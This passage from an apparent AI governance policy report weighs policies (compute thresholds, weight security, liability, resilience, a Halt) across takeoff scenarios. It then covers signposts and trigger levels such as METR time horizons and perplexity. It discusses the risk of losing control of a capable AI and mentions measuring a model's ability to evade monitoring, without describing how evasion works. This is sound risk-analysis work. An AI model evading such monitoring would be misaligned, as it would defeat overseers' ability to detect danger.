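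In practice, the figure has barely been open to revision. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a procedure for developers to show that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

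The Commission had the legal power to act quickly, but Kolt and colleagues noted that the Act does not specify what information should prompt a change. The regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts that Erben and colleagues recommend would help. The criteria for systemic risk may matter more than the computing threshold, because they could cover a dangerous model that needed little computing. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the same internal note gave those criteria a low priority.

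Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which large training runs to examine more closely. They work best in a gradual takeoff with few developers, and even then they need frequent revision. They would not work under a new paradigm that needs little compute, because no training run would be large enough to report.

### Weight security and limits on spread

Weight security prevents thieves from copying a model, and limits on spread prevent its owner from publishing it. Both are meant to keep dangerous abilities in few hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI systems that can do the work of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

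The two policies matter most in a fast takeoff with few developers, when one stolen or published model could give everyone a system months ahead of anything else available. They achieve much less when there are many developers, because open-weight models are only three months behind the leading models, according to the Government Office for Science. Under a cheap new paradigm, the policies would have to protect an idea, which researchers can take with them when they change jobs.

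One argument for limiting the spread of AI models does not depend on a forecast. A government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can take back published weights. Suppose that delaying publication for a year loses 10 units of benefit, and that publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous does 500 units of harm. If a year of testing would reveal the danger, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent.

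The same restrictions can concentrate power in a few companies and deprive defenders of useful tools. They may also fail to reduce the danger. Ansari cites work arguing that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. A government that restricts only its own companies takes on all the policy's drawbacks while foreign developers publish similar models.

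### Liability

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. Lawmakers do not need to predict which technology will be dangerous, so the rule can still apply if the AI paradigm changes. Liability also suits the frequent, moderate harms of a gradual takeoff, since courts and insurers have time to learn what counts as reasonable care.

Liability gives developers much weaker incentives to prevent catastrophes than to prevent smaller harms. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars has a 1 percent chance of causing 1 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution that could be worth 10 billion to everyone else. A private individual with a new algorithm would have even less to lose.

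When there are many developers, a victim may be unable to establish whether the original developer, a company that modified the model, or the person who ran it was at fault. In a fast takeoff, the harm could spread long before a court ruled.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would defeat several of the policies above. If they are right, society will need defenses that work no matter who has the technology, and they consider resilience the most neglected of these. A hospital that can operate without its computers, for example, is safer from an attack by a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controls.

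They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations will largely determine. Two of them set out this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote, although the agents have advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers.

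Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials may become the slowest step. They would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient, while others might welcome the delay or expect superintelligence to remove it. A government that learns to approve a vaccine or replace a vulnerable system more quickly will be better prepared in all four futures.

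Jackson adds a reason for self-interested governments to invest. He expects serious AI accidents to become routine, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. The country that gains most from AI may then be the one that loses least to accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while another starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. The second country nets 80 a year against the first's 60, so its total gain catches up twelve years after the first country started. Unlike a promise to pause, this policy does not require rivals to cooperate.

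*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed 25 billion dollars to societal resilience. The need for resilience is also growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks.

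The main objection to resilience is that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give biological weapons as an example and doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up. The argument about slow institutions also counts against resilience. If hospitals and utilities take years to adopt useful AI, they may take years to adopt new protections too, while an attacker needs nobody's approval. Jackson's case is about accidents well short of a global catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, resilience would help mainly through protections already in place.

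### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the risk of war between states. If governments believe that the first to reach AGI will permanently dominate its rivals, each has a reason to race, and a government that is losing may be tempted to attack. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States reduce the danger of a rival's lead by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter hostile military uses of AI.

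The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as missile submarines. Because these submarines could survive a surprise attack and strike back, neither side could expect to win by attacking first.

Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. This is close to the definition of a robust policy, and its attraction is that people with very different forecasts could support it. A country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough also has more room to be careful with its own systems.

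The strategy's weakness is that it mainly addresses danger from other countries. If a developer loses control of a very capable system, a strong deterrent against foreign governments may not help. Countermeasures also take time to build, and in a fast takeoff a rival's abilities could change faster than the defenses against them.

### Building the ability to halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They distinguish an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development worldwide. A Halt is the decision to use it and to keep frontier development stopped until researchers have good reason to think it can resume safely, which could take decades.

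Barnett and Scher compare this plan with a US government project to build advanced AI first, with today's light regulation, and with a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a standoff as a form of deterrence. The table gives Barnett and Scher's risk ratings for each path.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
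|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the low ones in the top row assume that countries agree on a Halt and enforce it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a Halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Enforcement would rely heavily on controlling specialized chips, and they list the viability of such controls as an open research question. A new AI paradigm that needed few chips could defeat a Halt, and a long Halt would give AI researchers time and a reason to look for one.

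Their best argument is for building the Off Switch before anyone agrees to use it. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival may still want to be able to stop a terrorist group or a reckless company. In the scoring example, licensing scored much higher than the cap in a gradual takeoff, but the cap scored 15 points higher in a fast one. If a fast takeoff has a 25 percent chance, being able to switch from licensing to the cap when one begins raises the average score by up to 3.75 points. The government should prepare if doing so lowers the score by less than that, and if it can expect to recognize a fast takeoff in time.

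### Policies that close off others

Some choices make later ones harder or impossible. Publishing a powerful model's weights rules out limiting its spread and leaves less for a Halt to control. Barnett and Scher point out that a US national project could start an arms race and break international norms. Rivals would then have less reason to trust an American offer to stop.

Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with good security. It works only if countries can see and damage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher explain that security would therefore have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get through. A government also cannot fully pursue both deterrence and the Rideout strategy, which would weaken the threat of sabotage by making AI projects harder to disrupt.

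Resilience and restriction can work against each other too. Strict limits on access may keep good tools from the people who defend software and hospitals. As companies build AI into power grids and other essential services, restricting its use in an emergency will become more disruptive. Operators can keep such restrictions feasible by maintaining ways to run without AI.

Several early actions do for AI what reserving the barrier site did for the harbor town. Governments can hire people who can test models, open channels for reporting incidents, and record where large numbers of advanced chips go. They can also write criteria for regulating dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold. Developers can secure their weights and wait before publishing models that are close to dangerous ability. People can support all of these actions without agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive, and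 none of them commits a government to a Halt.

### The policies in the four futures

In the table, E marks a verdict supported by some direct evidence from AI, and A marks one that rests on argument alone. Only 5 of the 32 verdicts are marked E, and all 5 concern a gradual takeoff, which is closer to what people have seen so far. No policy works fully under a cheap new paradigm, but three help. None of the three relies on counting chips, although government testers would still have to find out whom to test. The policies that work in a fast takeoff have to be ready before it begins.

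| Policy | Gradual takeoff, few developers | Gradual takeoff, many developers | Fast takeoff, few developers | Cheap new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Works (E) | Partly: too many models to test (A) | Partly: needs access to unreleased models (A) | Partly: staff can adapt, but tests may not work (A) |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Works (A) | Partly: misses many users of open models (A) | Weak: reports may come too late (A) | Partly: may give the first warning (A) |
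| Weight security | Works (A) | Weak: similar open models appear within months (E) | Works if ready in advance (A) | Fails: the secret is an idea (A) |
| Compute thresholds | Partly: need frequent revision (E) | Weak: miss distilled and modified models (E) | Partly: give early notice of large training runs (A) | Fails: no large run to count (A) |
| Liability | Works for harms a company can pay for (A) | Weak: fault is hard to trace (A) | Fails: courts are too slow (A) | Fails: the developer may have few assets (A) |
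| Societal resilience | Works (A) | Works (A) | Partly: only defenses already in place (A) | Partly: helps against any source, but not every attack (A) |
| Limits on the spread of models | Works (A) | Weak: other developers publish similar models (E) | Works if ready in advance (A) | Fails: anyone may rediscover the method (A) |
| Halt or cap on development | Partly: enforceable, but gives up many benefits (A) | Weak: too many parties to bind (A) | Works if ready in advance (A) | Fails: controls on chips miss it (A) |

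## Choosing which signs to watch

In a fast takeoff, several of the policies in the last section work only if someone prepared them beforehand. Planners therefore need signposts, which are quantities or events they watch to see which future is arriving or whether a policy is failing.

These two uses call for different signs. The harbor town watches average sea level to learn whether the rise is slow or fast. It also has to inspect the wall, which can crack at any sea level. With AI, a sudden speed-up in research would point to a fast takeoff. A theft of model weights would show that a company's security had failed, however fast AI was advancing. A government that watched only the pace of research could judge the speed of takeoff correctly and still not notice that a policy had failed.

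### Five tests of a signpost

A good signpost passes five tests:

- It moves before the harm does, early enough to leave time for the response.
- It looks different in different futures. Chip sales would probably rise in both a gradual and a fast takeoff, so they do little to separate the two.
- Someone can measure it in time. A figure that arrives two years late is useless in a takeoff that lasts months.
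- The people it measures cannot easily manipulate it.
- A named person or organization has the job of reading it and of telling those who can act.

The table applies these tests to the main candidates for AI. The verdicts are judgments, and no candidate passes every test.

| Sign | What it helps show | Early and quick to measure? | Hard to game? | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can finish alone | Speed of takeoff | Yes | Partly | METR |
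| Share of AI research done by AI | Speed of takeoff | Yes, inside the company | No | Mostly the companies |
| Computing and spending | Distribution | Yes | Mostly | Research groups and investors |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards | Yes, if testers get early access | No | Developers and government institutes |
| Gap between leading and open-weight models | Distribution | Yes | Partly | Epoch AI and others |
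| Incidents | Whether a policy is failing | Only if small harms come first | Partly | No single body |
| Labor-market data | How fast AI spreads through the economy | No | Yes | Statistical agencies |

### Length of tasks AI can finish alone

METR gives AI models software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

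Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models will reach 160-hour tasks in about seven months. The safeguard in the earlier example had to be ready by the time models reached that level, and it took 18 months to build, so a developer that started now would finish almost a year late.

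The sign is good evidence about the speed of takeoff, but its exact values depend on the tasks and the statistical methods. In January, METR (2026) noted that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Its revised set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent.

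Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also represent unequal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

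The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a very fast takeoff requires AI that can choose good research directions, the time horizon could make such a takeoff look closer than it is.

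### AI's share of AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the leading indicator most relevant to a rapid takeoff. It changes early because AI would have to speed up research before anyone could use the results.

Outsiders can hardly measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence is in AI companies' private records of code changes and experiments, and researchers' own impressions are unreliable. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

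A rise in the share of research that AI does may also produce little acceleration. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. Planners should therefore track how fast the research produces results as well as how much of it AI does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR tried to do this, and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

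### Computing and spending

The cost of training limits how many developers can compete. In early 2026, leading training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion, according to Sarma and colleagues. If that cost falls sharply, planners should expect more developers.

A company's total computing is a poor sign of takeoff, because the company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to develop its next model. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example disclosure, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing to making its AI more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. A sudden shift from customers to research could be an early sign of a takeoff that outsiders would otherwise miss.

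Companies would have a reason to relabel their capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly including a harmless activity does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. They also want a definition simple enough for experts to agree on how to apply it.

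### Why tests of ability wear out

Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers can run these tests before a model is released, but all tests of AI ability share some weaknesses.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues trace this process in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, while human experts scored around 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Major benchmarks often saturate within two years.

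Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. When researchers hid some of the answer options in the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions before. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret or replacing them every month.

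Contamination makes a model look better than it is. But a test can also understate what a model can do, which is more dangerous when safeguards depend on the result. A saturated test can't measure ability beyond what its hardest questions require. Testers may also give the model poor tools or too little time, and the model may not use its full ability.

Users can also improve a model after the test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. He used an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among models whose initial training on text had gone equally well, later releases scored about 6.9 points a year higher. The likely reason is better training in the later stages, and anyone with the weights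 can train a model further. A test at release is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### The gap between leading and open-weight models

The gap may be wider than the three months the Government Office for Science reported. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

Analysts also can't be sure whether the gap is growing. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year on Epoch's index. For the best models of any kind, Epoch has published estimates of 14 and 16.6 points a year. A three-month gap would grow to more than five months within a year if the higher estimate is right, but would hardly change if the lower one is.

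### Signs of harm outside the laboratory

Mengesha argues that developers should use outsiders' measurements of AI's effects on society, as well as technical measurements, to trigger a response. He mentions large-scale criminal use of AI agents and psychological harm to vulnerable people who talk to AI systems for long periods, both of which a developer's tests before release could miss.

Banks could report losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, and hospitals could record cases in which a chatbot seems to have contributed to a patient's crisis. A developer cannot change these figures by choosing an easier test. They are good signs that a policy is failing, though they come late and often have several possible causes. A new law requiring companies to report incidents will raise the count even if AI has become no more dangerous, so planners should also track how many organizations report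 and how serious each case is.

Labor-market data arrive even later. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found AI had minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024. A fast takeoff could begin well before job losses appeared in the statistics.

### RAND's ratings and indicators

Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people commonly use to judge when advanced AI will arrive.

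| Signal | Reliability | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing | High | AI needs computing, but computing alone is not enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Forecasters use different definitions and are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if designs or training methods change |
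| Predictions of a specific year | Low | Forecasters have no track record on this question |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A reliable signal may still be a poor signpost. For example, investment could rise whether takeoff was gradual or fast, and neither investment nor computing would reveal a new paradigm that needed little of either. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing used to train it, have a lower rating but may reveal more about the paradigm. If they broke down, that would be evidence that current methods were reaching a limit.

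Sarma and colleagues also listed five areas to monitor and described the state of each in early 2026. In one entry, they place leading models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to prevent memorization, but elsewhere in the report they give scores of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also describe models as weak at advanced mathematics in that entry, but by November an OpenAI model had begun producing groundbreaking mathematical results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

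| Area | RAND's description, early 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Well below experts on the hardest tests | Overtaken, most clearly in mathematics |
| Automation of AI research | AI boosts productivity, but people direct the research | Partly overtaken: research has sped up, but models remain weaker at judgment |
| Economic value | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics | Needs newer data than the Danish study |
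| Investment in computing | Leading training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Probably too low if spending has kept growing |
| Abilities relevant to national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Doubtful for software, where models finish week-long tasks |

A list of indicators needs an owner with the money to keep it current. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and skilled analysts, live monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

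### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use the results to inform common safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Testers show the model a text it has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

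$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent the first time and 32 percent the second. Its log-perplexity, for which lower is better, is (0.69 + 1.14) / 2, or about 0.92.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model behind the mathematical results about 0.76. At these scores, the models typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

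Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, also calls for shared standards. But the company has not specified the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

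Perplexity is useful as a signpost because developers can measure it before they finish training a model. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which the amount of computing used does not. But it gives little idea of which dangers are coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

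Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

- Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.
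- Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not scores. In Ivanov's extreme example of a misleading score, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

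In Ivanov's study, open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, about half of their overall gain of 13.3 points. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which he considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by half at most. That could still be worthwhile, but planners would have to track the remaining progress by other means.

### Signs that disagree

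Relying on one sign can mislead, as two OpenAI models show. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876, against 0.902), so an official who looked only at loss would have considered GPT-4.5 more advanced. But on Anthropic's index of general ability, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, according to oaoage. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason through problems, and loss does not measure that skill.

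Both measurements could be right. Together, they show that o3's advantage came from the later stages of training, so a rule that covered only the first stage would have missed it. Anthropic now plans to combine measures of overall ability, ability to evade monitoring, and AI's effect on the speed of AI research.

Using several signs also reduces mistakes if their errors are independent. If each of three signs is wrong one time in five, planners who follow the majority will be wrong about one time in ten. But if all three rely on the same contaminated benchmark, they may all be wrong together, and using three is then no better than using one. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Incident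 reports or audited records of computing would be more independent evidence.

### Signs of a new paradigm

Reasoning models were a change within the present paradigm, but they show how a larger change might look. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over part of that period, Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models and by 6 without them. When ability rises much faster than expected from loss or computing power, developers have probably found another way to improve their models.

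Such a change takes time to confirm. Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model can span about five points, as it did for OpenAI's first small reasoning model. A trend rising 14 points a year would take more than seven months to get that far ahead of one rising 6 points a year.

A new paradigm that needs little computing would be even harder to detect. Perplexity might not apply to a system that does not predict text. The most useful sign would probably be the least computing anyone has needed to reach a given level of ability. Planners could track this figure for published models, and a steep drop would suggest that small groups might soon catch up. But a secret breakthrough might come without warning, so planners cannot wait for a signpost before building defenses against it.

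## Setting trigger levels and the responses tied to them

After choosing a signpost, planners have to choose its trigger, the value at which a decision is due. For AI, the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because models keep improving while people test them, argue about the results and build a safeguard.

### Working backwards from the harm

Flood planners find the latest safe date for a decision by taking the date when the current measure will stop working and subtracting the lead time, which is the time needed to put the next measure in place. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) point out in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* that lead time depends on the site as well as the measure, since builders may first have to remove older works. AI planners can do the same calculation with capability levels instead of dates.

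Suppose an ability doubles every $d$ months and becomes dangerous at level $D$. If testing, deciding and building the safeguard take $L$ months in total, the ability will double $L/d$ times before the safeguard is ready. The trigger $T$ therefore has to satisfy

$$T \le D \times 2^{-L/d}$$

Figures from the Government Office for Science give a rough value for $d$. The length of software task that the best models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024 was almost the same, at 89 days. The November estimate was slightly longer, at about 3.6 months.

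Now suppose a developer needs a data center secure enough to stop thieves from copying its model's weights. The data center takes 12 months to get ready, and it must be working by the time models can do 160-hour tasks. If task length doubles every three months, it will double four times in those 12 months, so the trigger is 1/16 of the dangerous level, or 10 hours. If the doubling time halves to 1.5 months, there will be eight doublings, and the trigger drops to 1/256, or about 38 minutes.

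A trigger that is safe in a gradual takeoff can fail in a fast one. If the developer set its trigger at 10 hours and the pace of progress then doubled, models would reach 160-hour tasks in six months, with the data center half built. By the time the data center opened, models could be doing 2,560-hour tasks, more than a year's work for one person.

The table shows the highest safe trigger for different lead times, with the dangerous level still at 160 hours.

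| Task length doubles every | 12-month lead time | 6-month lead time | 3-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 hours | 88 hours | 119 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 1.5 months | 38 minutes | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 weeks | under 1 second | about 1 minute | 1.8 hours |

A trigger of under a second is useless. If the ability doubles every two weeks, a developer that needs 12 months to respond has to start before the takeoff begins.

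Only the ratio of lead time to doubling time matters, so halving the lead time makes up for a doubling of the pace. The developer could choose a site, obtain permits and order the slowest equipment now, which might cut the remaining work to six months. It could then raise the trigger from 10 hours to 40, or keep it at 10 and stay safe if the pace doubled. Preparation costs money even if nobody ever needs the data center, but usually much less than building it after a false alarm.

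### Allowing for changes of pace and errors

Progress may already have sped up. Lifland and colleagues reported that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If task lengths had been doubling every three months and their growth sped up by the same factor, the safe trigger for the data center would be about 4 hours for a speedup of 1.3 and 2 minutes for a speedup of 3. METR's figures for public models show no such jump, but those models may lag behind the ones a company uses internally.

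Developers can deal with this by setting a trigger on the pace of progress itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one that Anthropic adopted. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Including expectations lets the company act before the data are conclusive. A developer that reached such a threshold could recalculate all its other triggers with a shorter doubling time.

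Lead time also has to include the delay before anyone notices that a model has reached the trigger. According to METR, one evaluation of task length typically takes at least one to two weeks. The gap between evaluations can add a longer delay. If a developer tests its models only every six months, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If task length doubles every three months, the trigger would have to be four times lower to allow for this.

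The measurements may be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. If the task lengths are too low by that factor, the data center's trigger should be about 4 hours instead of 10. A doubling time 10 percent shorter would lower the trigger only to about 7 hours.

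Testers can more reliably measure whether a model has reached a low trigger than a high one. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. A 10-hour trigger was below that limit, but the dangerous level of 160 hours was far above it.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but some abilities appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2 percent of them before OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 percent. A trigger at 10 percent would have given no warning. For abilities like this, planners can tie the trigger to something that grows more smoothly, or have the safeguard ready before training the next model.

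### False and missed alarms

Lowering a trigger level reduces missed alarms, which leave people unprepared for a real danger, but increases false alarms, which lead them to respond to a danger that does not exist.

Let $F$ be the cost of responding needlessly, $M$ the loss from failing to respond to a real danger, and $p$ the probability that the danger is real. Responding has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Responding is the better choice when

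$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help an amateur build a weapon. Holding the model back while engineers build a filter would cost $300 million if the model is harmless. Releasing it without the filter would do $5.7 billion of damage if it is dangerous. The developer should hold it back if the chance of danger is above 0.3/(0.3 + 5.7), or 5 percent.

The developer then has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, given the test result. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer should still act on every alarm, even though about five out of six would be false.

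But $F$ should also include the loss of trust from repeated false alarms. If that loss adds $900 million, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, and a single alarm falls just short of it. A second alarm from an equally good, independent test would raise the chance of danger to 62 percent, but planners have to include the time for that test in the lead time.

This rule works only if people can put rough figures on $F$ and $M$, though the figures may not need to be precise because only their ratio matters. If one side puts the damage at $1 billion and the other at $100 billion, their thresholds are 23 percent and 0.3 percent. A 16 percent chance of danger falls between those thresholds, so the rule cannot settle the dispute. There is also no agreed dollar value for human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

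Another problem is that the developer pays for the delay, while the public suffers most of the damage. If a court could make the developer pay at most $500 million, the developer's own threshold would be 37.5 percent, and it would release the model. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the trigger, or at least to approve it.

When people cannot agree on the costs, they may still agree on a cheap first response. Suppose one side expects $1 billion of damage and the other expects more, and two more weeks of testing would cost $2 million and reveal the danger if it existed. Testing is then worthwhile for the first side if the probability of danger is above 0.2 percent, and for the other at an even lower probability, so both should support testing after an alarm.

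### How long a change takes to detect

A change of pace is hard to see in noisy data, as sea-level research shows. Along the Dutch coast, the sea can rise or fall for several years in a row at ten or more times the long-term global rate. In *Evidence of regional sea-level rise acceleration for the North Sea*, Riccardo Riva and colleagues analyzed eight tide records, each about a century long, and found that the rise had sped up in the early 1990s, from 1.7 to 2.7 millimeters a year. The finding is reliable only for records that continue past 2015, more than 20 years after the change. TU Delft, where they did the work, reports that the method can also detect an acceleration in a 40-year record, but only if the record continues for 20 years after the acceleration begins.

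Researchers can detect more by removing known sources of noise. *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands* corrected the records for wind and a long tidal cycle, which revealed an acceleration that began in the 1960s, three decades earlier than the change Riva and colleagues had found. The sea rose by about 1.5 millimeters a year between 1940 and 1959, and by 3 millimeters a year between 2000 and 2019.

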